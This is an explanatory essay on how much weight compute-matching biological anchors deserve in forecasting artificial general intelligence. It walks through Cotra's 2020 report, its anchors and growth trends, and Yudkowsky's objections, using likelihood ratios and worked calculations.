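# How much weight computing-power estimates deserve in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

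## What is in dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Forecasters disagree by decades about when developers will build it. Some of them draw on biology, because the human brain is the one known example of a general intelligence. They can estimate how much calculation a brain performs, or how much went into a lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution, and ask when AI developers will have a similar amount available. This is called a compute-matching estimate, and the biological figure used as a guess at what AGI requires is called its anchor.

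Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Because the totals are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^17 is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, larger than 10^15. Some figures are totals, while others are speeds, measured in FLOP per second. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took a total of about 10^23 FLOP, which would take a machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second roughly three years.

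The brain's computing speed is uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put it at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Scott Alexander (2022) summarizes the reasoning in *Biological Anchors*. A brain has about 10^15 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), each passes a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP. The dispute is over whether forecasters can learn anything from such a number about the year AGI will arrive.

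Simply comparing computing speeds clearly does not settle when AGI will arrive. As Alexander noted, a supercomputer in Japan could already perform 10^17 FLOP per second, and nobody had built AGI with it. One response is that the comparison was worthless from the start. Another is that it left something out, such as the far larger amount of compute needed to train a system than to run it, and that a better estimate could correct this.

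The people on the two sides do not all forecast the same event. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known compute-matching estimate, and Holden Karnofsky, who defended it, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra thinks such a change may well come from many interacting systems, in which case the world could be transformed before any single program met the definition of AGI. The two events are similar enough that the arguments about evidence apply to both, but a date forecast for one may not hold for the other.

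### Evidence as a matter of degree

Suppose a customer wonders whether a corner shop is open on a public holiday. Based on past holidays, she thinks there is a 25% chance that it is. This is her prior, the probability she assigns before seeing new evidence. She then sees that the shop's lights are on. On holidays, the lights are on 90% of the time when the shop is open and 30% of the time when it is closed. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and here it is 90 divided by 30, or 3.

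She combines the two by multiplying her prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 3, or even odds, so her posterior (the probability she should hold afterwards) is 50%.

Other clues would change her estimate less. If a bicycle stands outside on 22% of the holidays when the shop is open and on 20% of those when it is closed, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and seeing the bicycle would raise her estimate from 25% to only about 27%. Ten independent clues of the same strength would have a combined ratio of about 2.6 and raise it to 46%. Only a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 would leave her estimate unchanged. The day's winning lottery number has that ratio, since any given number is equally likely whether the shop is open or shut. Saying that a clue is no evidence is therefore a much stronger claim than saying it is weak evidence,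 and it needs a correspondingly stronger argument.

With AGI there are many hypotheses instead of two, one for each year in which it might arrive, and a forecaster spreads probability across all of them. The background distribution, which serves as the prior, is the probabilities the forecaster holds before taking the anchor into account. Forecasters usually summarise such a distribution with a median and a credible interval. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A credible interval is a range of years that contains a stated share of the probability. Cotra's report, for instance, gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. Her median was therefore 2052, and the years from 2031 to 2100 were a credible interval of almost 70%. A little over 20% remained for later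 dates or for never.

An anchor fits into this scheme in the same way as the lit window. The observation is that brains run at, say, 10^15 FLOP per second, and the hypotheses are the various amounts of compute that AGI might require. Perhaps intelligence inherently takes a lot of computation, whether in a brain or a machine. In that case, a modest figure for the brain is more probable if AGI requires little compute than if it requires a lot, and it should shift a forecaster towards smaller requirements and earlier dates. But if the brain's figure would have been just as probable whatever AGI required, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every pair of hypotheses, and the background distribution should not change.

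### How the argument unfolded

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. People disagree about whether he also expected human-level AI in that year or nearer to 2030. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She released *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) for comment on 18 September of that year, warning that its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Epoch AI, a research group that later produced a visual guide to her method, describes it as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that timing can be estimated from something measurable.

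Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI safety research, attacked the whole approach in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, among others, and tells them to throw their figures away. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), describing Cotra's work as a tool for adjusting one's expectations, not a complete forecast. In an earlier piece, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method very useful.

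The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute twice. In 2022 he sided narrowly with Cotra, jokingly praising her report with the words "I do not make an update of literally zero". After checking the report against four more years of evidence, Alexander (2026) judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of her premises had held up well but that her headline date was about twenty years too late. He recommended making only small updates in response to such forecasts. The exchange was heated partly because it had practical stakes. In his 2022 review, Alexander put Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, so a forecast that its staff believed could affect which research was funded.

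### Four meanings of "uninformative"

A critic who calls a compute-matching estimate uninformative may mean that it is unrelated to when AGI will arrive, that it is only negligibly related, that better evidence makes it redundant, or that it misleads forecasters more than it helps them. These claims are easy to confuse, and passages in Yudkowsky's essay support at least three of them. Each claim needs a different argument, and a reply that refutes one may not refute the others.

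Independence is the claim that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, as with the lottery number. Yudkowsky comes closest to it when he says of an estimate that evolution performed 10^43 operations in producing the human brain, "It's just not a relevant fact." To establish independence, a critic has to show that nothing that influences the biological figure also affects how much compute AGI requires. Listing the differences between brains and computers is not enough, because two very different things can still vary together. One plausible connection is enough to defeat the claim. Karnofsky proposes one when he suggests that humans can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which would make evolution's total relevant even if it is a poor central guess.

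Elsewhere in the dialogue, Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim. When the imagined Open Philanthropy presses him on whether his objections are consistent with one another, he restates his view as being that the biological estimate "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at all". This allows the estimate some weight, so the disagreement becomes one about how much. The answer depends on how many orders of magnitude the anchor could be wrong by and how uncertain the forecaster was beforehand. An estimate that is good only to within ten orders of magnitude is of little use to a forecaster who has already narrowed the computing requirement down to five, but very useful to one who had allowed for fifty.

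Strong evidence can leave a reader's median unchanged, so the size of the shift is a poor measure of the evidence's strength. Evidence that agrees with what a forecaster already believes may instead narrow the interval around the median. In 2022, Alexander found that Cotra's forecast, in the 2050s, fell between a date in the 2040s from the forecasting site Metaculus and one in the 2060s from a survey of AI experts. He already believed something like the average of those two dates, so he saw no need to work out how much weight her report deserved.

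Whether evidence is redundant depends on what else the forecaster knows. If the corner shop has a neon sign on the same switch as its lights, the sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the lights, for someone who can see only the sign. The ratio falls to 1 for someone who has already seen the lights. Statisticians say that the lights screen off the sign, meaning that the sign provides no further evidence once the lights are known. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply reported something similar, having already changed their expectations in response to GPT-3 and then found no new evidence in Cotra's report. Karnofsky grants a similar point. He does not think the report gives a person who expects AGI soon, on grounds unrelated to biology, any positive reason to reconsider. He had in mind readers who start from the common intuition that transformative AI is nowhere near and can be ignored.

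An estimate can therefore be redundant for one person and informative for another. It can also become less useful as more direct evidence comes in, so a judgment that is right for 2026 may have been wrong for 2020. The critic has to show that the other evidence already includes the information the estimate provides. Showing that better evidence exists is not enough, because a weak clue can still add a little to a strong one if the two are independent.

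The charge of harm is mainly about how the estimates affect forecasters. Yudkowsky tells the defenders of the 10^43 estimate that every second of attention they give it "is making you stupider", and he wants Cotra's model thrown out so that it cannot unduly influence anyone's thinking. In the shop example, the customer makes this kind of mistake if she sees the bicycle and treats its likelihood ratio as 9. She ends up at 75% when she should be at 27%, and would have been closer to the right answer if she had ignored the bicycle. One way this can happen with numbers is what psychologists call the "anchoring effect": people tend to stay too close to a figure they have just encountered, even when they know it is a poor one.

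Whether compute-matching estimates do this kind of damage depends on how people respond to them, which an analysis of brains and computer chips cannot show. Yudkowsky expects readers to give a long, careful report with many alternative calculations more authority, however many caveats it contains. Karnofsky objects that this misdescribes how his foundation handled the work, which it released as a draft in several Google documents and never promoted as authoritative. Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* extended the complaint to institutions. He believed that badly founded forecasts had controlled funding, and he gave Cotra's estimate as an example. Even if he is right, the estimate could still be informative, with a likelihood ratio some way from 1. The obvious remedy would then be to give it less weight, and the case for discarding it entirely would depend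 on whether forecasters who have seen the number can keep its weight small.

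## How a biological figure is turned into a date

A compute-matching estimate depends on how much compute AGI would require and how much a developer could buy in each future year. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used biology only to estimate the requirement, in its case for transformative AI (TAI). Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, allowing researchers two to five years of effort. She used trends in prices, budgets and algorithms to estimate how much developers could buy.

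### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed and took 10^15 FLOP per second as her central value. His range is wide because its inputs are uncertain. The figures Cotra took from him run from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which gives between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals a second in all. To reach the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP per second, each signal would have to be worth about 50 FLOP instead of one. That is conceivable, since Alexander mentions research in *Biological Anchors* suggesting that some computation happens inside dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. He thought the range was broad enough to allow for such surprises, as long as they did not all shift the estimate in the same direction.

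Cotra then assumed that an artificial system would need about ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She based this partly on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her. He found that human technologies tended to use ten to a thousand times more energy than their natural counterparts.

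The next step is to estimate the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Larger networks need more examples to set their parameters. Existing networks used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and Cotra expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

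Training compute is then a product of three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra estimated the number of examples from how data requirements had grown with model size in earlier systems. Her central formula was 1,700 times the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. Her example was a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. It would run at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, between the rates for a bee's brain and a mouse's. It would have about 3 × 10^9 parameters and so need about 6.5 × 10^10 examples. If each example is an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training run would have cost roughly $200 million.

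For the brain-sized model, the same formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples. Training would take 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP if each example lasted one second, and about 2 × 10^38 FLOP if each lasted a year.

### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word in a sentence, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible, and called this her largest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three parts, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and treated them as separate anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years.

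The case for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently current systems learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet in 2020 the model was far less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as humans do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to produce a model that had developed one itself. Evolution improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, and telling which of two models learned better might take about as long.

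The horizon could be shorter for several reasons. People can give feedback on early steps without waiting for the final result, and a long piece of reasoning can be broken into short ones. Some skills also matter more than others. A game of Dota 2 took about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained a system with a horizon of about two minutes that played very well because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

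Most useful work probably mixes skills with different horizons, which makes the average hard to estimate. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The biology of the brain does not determine this fraction. Lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the compute required by about 150,000.

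### The full set of anchors

The other three anchors use different biological quantities. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, the time from birth to about age 32, to get 10^24 FLOP. She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do and partly because evolution may have equipped babies with knowledge that a model would have to learn.

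The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8, and a horizon of one to 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then grew into large brains, and that researchers might do something similar. Cotra was sceptical because mice have genomes of almost the same size as ours, so by this reasoning the video-game learner should have cost only a few million dollars to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learned complex new skills that quickly.

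For the evolution anchor, she estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems had performed since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed an average population of 10^21 creatures, each performing as much computation as a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Treating every animal as a worm makes fairly little difference to the total. By the same method, all the humans alive today perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms.

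Each anchor is a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, and the table gives its median. The weight is the probability Cotra gave to that anchor being roughly right.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation to age 32, with a large upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
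| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

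The figures in the table come from Cotra's report of July 2020. Other accounts give different numbers. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts five anchors and puts evolution at 10^45 FLOP, while Yudkowsky's dialogue puts it at 10^43. Epoch AI gives the three horizons weights of 15%, 30% and 20%.

Cotra based one adjustment in the table on AI progress to date rather than on biology. She reasoned that if a modest amount of compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing system, AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

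The weights are also judgments. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. She wrote that how she divided the probability among the anchors with smaller requirements was even more debatable.

### What developers can afford

Cotra projected three trends to 2100. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. The price had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she gave weight to a longer and faster historical trend and to promising new chips. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Cotra considered the price forecast most solid to about 2040, after which it became "substantially more murky and likely incorrect", and that Cotra had not interviewed hardware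 experts or read the industry's own forecasts.

She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, up from a few million dollars in 2020, and the cost to then double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Alexander calculates that this would be around $100 billion by 2040. For comparison, the US spent about 0.5% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at the project's height.

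The last trend is algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, depending on the anchor. She assumed slower progress for anchors that implied a low requirement, because they left less room for improvement. She spent less time on this trend than on any other main part of the model, and it later proved to contain her largest error.

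In a rounded calculation for 2040, the price of computing has halved eight times, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30. If algorithmic progress has also halved the requirement eight times, the short-horizon median has fallen from 10^31 to about 4 × 10^28, which a developer could afford many times over. The medium-horizon median has fallen to about 1.2 × 10^32, still about 45 times more than $100 billion could buy. Cotra made this comparison for each year, using the full distribution for each anchor. The probability for a given year is the weighted share of the requirements that developers could afford by then.

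The result was the forecast given earlier, with a median of 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. The chance by 2100 could not have exceeded 90%, because Cotra assumed that AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than the evolution anchor implied. She rounded the median to 2050 for her own forecast. Epoch AI reports that she thought the model overestimated the chance of AI arriving by early dates, when regulation or other obstacles might delay it, and underestimated the chance by late dates, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

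These are probabilities that a certain training run will be affordable. Treating them as a forecast of transformative AI assumes that compute is the only major obstacle. Karnofsky thinks it probably is not. Developers also need suitable training data and enough chances for the model to practise the task.

### Why a large error in the anchor moves the date so little

A much simpler calculation brings out the most surprising property of the method. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, then

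years to wait = (log10 of required compute − log10 of available compute) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Log10 counts orders of magnitude, so log10 of 10^35 is 35. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from the 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3 to 10^35. He puts Cotra's expected growth at 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. Dividing 12 by 0.556 gives 21.6 years, or about 2042 counting from 2020. Cotra's median is a decade later, partly because growth in her model slows over time.

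When compute grows by the same factor every year, even a very large error in the anchor moves the date by a modest number of years. If the anchor is wrong by a factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude, the date moves by about 5.4 years (3 divided by 0.556). The lifetime and evolution medians differ by a factor of ten trillion, which corresponds to only 23 years.

This is why such a vague anchor can look useful. Alexander's imaginary pessimist complains that estimates spanning seventeen orders of magnitude barely constrain anything, yet Alexander also found that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. He then changed her inputs to match his own views. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, dropped the genome anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, slower falls in the price of compute, and faster algorithmic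 progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weaker evidence that the forecast is robust than it seems, because some of his changes pushed the date later and others pulled it earlier.

The 5.4-year figure also depends on the growth rate. Cotra's assumptions imply slower growth in later decades, as one trend after another reaches its limit. The table shows how many years the same thousandfold error would shift the forecast at each stage, assuming that prices and algorithmic requirements both halve every 2.5 years.

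| What is still growing | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Delay from a thousandfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute at a steady 3.6 times a year | 0.556 | 5.4 years |
| Spending doubling every two years, with prices and algorithms improving | 0.391 | 7.7 years |
| Spending only as fast as GDP (3% a year), with prices and algorithms improving | 0.254 | 12 years |
| Spending as fast as GDP, with algorithms improving but prices flat | 0.133 | 23 years |
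| Spending as fast as GDP, with prices and algorithms flat | 0.013 | 234 years |

Hadshar's comparison shows that, in the full model, two forecasters can accept the same biological anchors and still get dates decades apart if their growth assumptions differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted chip prices, spending on AI and gains in training efficiency. With their median forecasts in place of Cotra's, and her anchors unchanged, the model gave a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, whereas Cotra's inputs had given about 46% by 2050. By 2023 some of the superforecasters' numbers already looked too low, so the comparison is not a reason to prefer their dates.

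### Nostalgebraist's objection

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the decades-long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually have enough to build AGI by almost any method, even one as wasteful as simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The biological figures would then add little to a conclusion that already follows from the hardware forecast.

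Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's also assumes no meteor will hit the Earth first. He argued that her model is still useful for calculating when AI will arrive if growth continues. He added that AGI now seems likely to come before Moore's Law breaks down, so the assumption of continued growth did not matter much.

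He is right that growth alone does not produce a date. If computing power grew by a factor of 3.6 a year from 10^23 FLOP, it would reach the lifetime median of 10^28 in about nine years and the evolution median of 10^41 in about 32. Someone who knew only the growth rate could not choose between them. But the comparison with a meteor is too generous. A forecaster can ignore a meteor strike because it is very unlikely, whereas Cotra herself expected prices to level off and spending to reach a limit.

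If computing prices fall by six orders of magnitude and then stop, as her limits assume, a dollar will buy 10^23 FLOP. Alexander put half a percent of US GDP at about $100 billion in 2022, so 1% of GDP, growing at 3% a year, would be about $2 trillion in 2100. That would buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Without algorithmic progress, this would be enough for the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, but the long-horizon median would require 500 times as much. An error of three orders of magnitude in the anchor could therefore determine whether the training run is possible this century.

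The objection is therefore strongest against the higher anchors, whose dates depend on many decades of further growth. It is weaker against the lower ones, since the lifetime median was only five orders of magnitude above GPT-3 and developers could cover much of that distance by spending more money. Alexander also accepted nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers. He concluded that algorithmic progress was "where all the action was", though nostalgebraist had mentioned it almost as an aside, as another number that readers should not trust too far.

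## The argument that the estimate carries no information

Yudkowsky presents his argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through several imagined conversations. It starts from what determines the date of AGI and can be summarized in five premises.

1. The date depends on how much compute developers have, how much they know about cognition and algorithms, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge.
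2. Forecasters can graph the growth of available compute and extend the line.
3. They cannot graph the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much compute AGI requires at any given level of it.
4. Biology does not fill the gap. The brain shows only what evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.
5. When an outcome depends on several factors, ignorance of any one of them is enough to defeat the forecast.

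He concludes that the biological figure doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, however carefully someone calculates it. In his view, Moravec relied on the figure because it was something he could estimate, even though it had no bearing on the date.

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a joke he calls "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Suppose someone guesses that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190. The law then implies that someone will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. Even if the law were reliable, that date would be worthless because the guesser had no basis for the 200, and trying several other ways of guessing it would not help. The law would still show that the danger was growing. Yudkowsky similarly argues that there will eventually be enough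 computing power for AGI, because hardware is improving and the amount needed is falling as researchers learn more, but that nobody can say when.

Both sides agree on much of this. Cotra's model has the same components, and she was open about how uncertain the requirement was. They disagree about how much ignorance makes a forecast worthless. If nobody had any idea what IQ it takes to destroy the world, the 15-year date would be worthless. But if somebody had good reason to put the minimum between 190 and 250, the law would give a range of 0 to 90 years, which is vague but still rules out 200 years.

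One commenter on the essay applied this reasoning to the brain. Nobody knows how efficiently AI systems will use compute compared with a brain, and the ratio changes over time, but a forecaster can still put a probability distribution on it. Another commenter, Samuel Dylan Martin, thought such a correction would be so uncertain that "you're back where you started". That would be true if the ratio could be anything, but Yudkowsky does not think it could. He is confident that sufficiently skilled builders could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He also dismisses the idea that AGI might require simulating every neurotransmitter molecule.

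Other commenters, Adam Shimi and Daniel Kokotajlo, argued over whether any of Cotra's model is still useful if the objection is right. Shimi read Yudkowsky as saying that anyone who knew how to turn compute into AGI would know how to build it, in which case AGI would be very close. Kokotajlo agreed that Cotra's six anchors should not receive all the probability. He replaced them with his own distribution over orders of magnitude, partly informed by the biology, and kept the rest of her framework. Shimi answered that the objection still applied, because Kokotajlo still needed evidence about how much compute AGI requires.

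Kokotajlo does need such evidence, but it could be much cruder than a design for AGI. Someone who has never built a house can watch a neighbour build one and learn that it takes months rather than hours, even if she plans to use different materials.

### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky uses the brain's power consumption to argue that the brain is the wrong place to look for this evidence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. It would be absurd to conclude that AGI will also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky argues that if forecasters may date AGI by matching the brain's computation, they should be equally free to match its power use. He concludes that there must be something wrong with matching resources in general.

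The obvious reply is that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky answers that they also use computation in very different ways. People notice the difference with energy because they know how cells and chips consume it, but they don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will. He concludes that a forecaster should not expect much correlation between the brain's use of computation and the first AGI's, because "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He adds that anyone who learned the details would see that the comparison is futile, and that forecasters should allow for this in advance.

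Yudkowsky argues that the brain may use a great many operations for something a chip could do with few. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so any quick mental task has to take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, while the reverse is not true in general. Yudkowsky imagines writing a spreadsheet program for a computer that runs at 100 cycles a second. The program might need a billion processors, but that would not mean that spreadsheets inherently take so much computation.

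The 20-watt argument works against anyone who thinks a forecast can be based on any resource. A forecaster who uses compute need not think so, because compute seems more closely connected than power to what a system can do. Engineers can run the same program on two chips and get the same answers, even if one chip draws a hundred times as much power. Power affects what a computer can do only through the number of operations it can perform. Once a forecaster knows what calculations a system performs, its electricity consumption is therefore no further guide to its abilities.

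Yudkowsky could accept this and still say that it does not help, because how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute depends on knowledge. He writes that the compute and the watts an AGI needs, relative to a brain, are "equally always decreasing" as technology improves. He could also point out that supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^13 operations a second, in 2008, and AGI did not follow. This is a good reason not to treat the brain's figure as a central estimate, but the figure is still relevant, because the ratio between AGI's compute and the brain's can be large and changing and still have limits.

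The comparison of watts is useless because engineers have better evidence than the brain. They can calculate how much power an AI system will use from the number of operations it performs and the energy each one takes. Nobody in 2020 had an equivalent way to calculate how much compute AGI would take. Yudkowsky may be right that a forecaster who understood both brains and AGI would stop comparing them, but one reason would be that she could then calculate the requirement directly. That reason doesn't justify ignoring the comparison while she still can't do the calculation.

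Yudkowsky himself argues from energy efficiency to computational efficiency. He estimates that the brain's computing is about half a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows, while ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells and is over 1.5 billion years old, may be close to 100% efficient. The brain's "software" for general intelligence is much newer than neurons or the enzyme, so he expects it to be far from efficient too. One commenter disputed that biology is wasteful, noting that cells copy DNA with no more than about ten times the minimum possible energy. Another replied that the question was how efficiently the brain uses computation, not energy. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's half-million figure, so his conclusion rests mainly on the differences between brains and chips as computers.

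More direct evidence would come from other cases in which people have built something that evolution also produced. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a defender of the anchors said they rest on the assumption that, at any given time, human technology differs from nature by about the same factor across fields. The defender called the existing support for this, an eight-page document, "very small and fragile", and suggested comparing more pairs of natural and artificial things and checking whether the gap was also steady in 1950 or 2000. If it was, the brain's figure would help predict AGI's requirement even before anyone understood why. If the gap varied wildly between fields, the comparison to an unknown key and an unknown lock would be much more accurate.

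### What if the brain's figure were different?

One way to test whether a forecaster treats the estimate of the brain's computing power as evidence is to ask what she would do if it changed. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the brain performs 10^10 operations a second, or 10^25, instead of about 10^15. The higher figure is a useful extreme, though it is physically implausible, since the brain's 20 watts can erase only about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature.

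In Cotra's model, the number of parameters rises in proportion to the brain's speed, and the number of training examples rises with the 0.8 power of the parameters, so training compute rises with the 1.8 power of the brain's speed. If the brain performed 10^10 operations a second, her medium-horizon median would fall by nine orders of magnitude, to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size would have cost about $300 million in 2020. If the brain performed 10^25 operations a second, the median would rise by 18 orders of magnitude, to 3 × 10^52 FLOP, far more than she thought anyone could afford this century.

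Yudkowsky says that reading Cotra's report did not influence his estimates "in the slightest". But her figure for the brain's computing power was within two orders of magnitude of Moravec's, which he had known since he was twelve. He may already have taken a similar figure into account, so a better test of whether such figures matter to his forecast is how he would react to a surprising one.

He believes that a textbook from the future could explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He would presumably be less confident of that if the only general intelligence ever observed needed 10^25 operations a second. If it needed only 10^10, he ought to be more confident that a modest computer would do, because he could say that researchers had long had enough hardware and lacked only the knowledge.

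Estimates of the brain's computing power matter to AGI forecasts because AGI and the brain are solutions to similar problems. The compute each needs depends on how hard general intelligence is as a computing problem. It also depends on how wasteful the design is, and evolution produced one design while engineers will produce the other. A surprisingly high figure for the brain might be due to waste in the evolved design, which has no bearing on AGI, or to the difficulty of the problem, which would suggest that AGI needs more compute too.

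If the forecaster's uncertainties about these things are independent and bell-shaped on a scale of orders of magnitude, a standard statistical result shows how far she should move:

change in expected AGI requirement = surprise in the brain's figure × d² ÷ (d² + w²)

Here d is her uncertainty about the difficulty of the problem and w is her uncertainty about evolution's waste, each measured as a standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical error). Suppose d is two orders of magnitude and w is three. She should then shift her estimate of the computing power required by 4/13, or about 31%, of any surprise about the brain's computing power. If she had expected the brain to run at 10^15 and it turned out to run at 10^10, she would lower her estimate by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. With effective compute growing at 3.6 times a year, this would move her forecast date 2.8 years earlier.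 If d were four and w were one, she would shift her estimate by 94% of the surprise and move her date 8.5 years earlier.

The formula does not include how wasteful engineers are, which depends on the future knowledge that Yudkowsky says nobody can predict. Not knowing this adds to the remaining uncertainty but does not cancel the shift of 2.8 years. A shift of that size could still look trivial in a forecast that is uncertain by decades. This counts against his premise that ignorance of any one factor defeats the forecast, and fits much better with the milder claim that the brain's figure provides very little information.

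The brain's figure would make no difference only if the forecaster already knew how hard the problem is, so that d was zero, if other evidence made the figure redundant, or if evolution were less wasteful on harder problems by exactly enough to hide the difficulty. Yudkowsky seems fairly sure that general intelligence takes little compute for someone who really understands it, so his d may be small, which would explain why he finds the figure so unhelpful. A forecaster who does not share that confidence can learn more from it.

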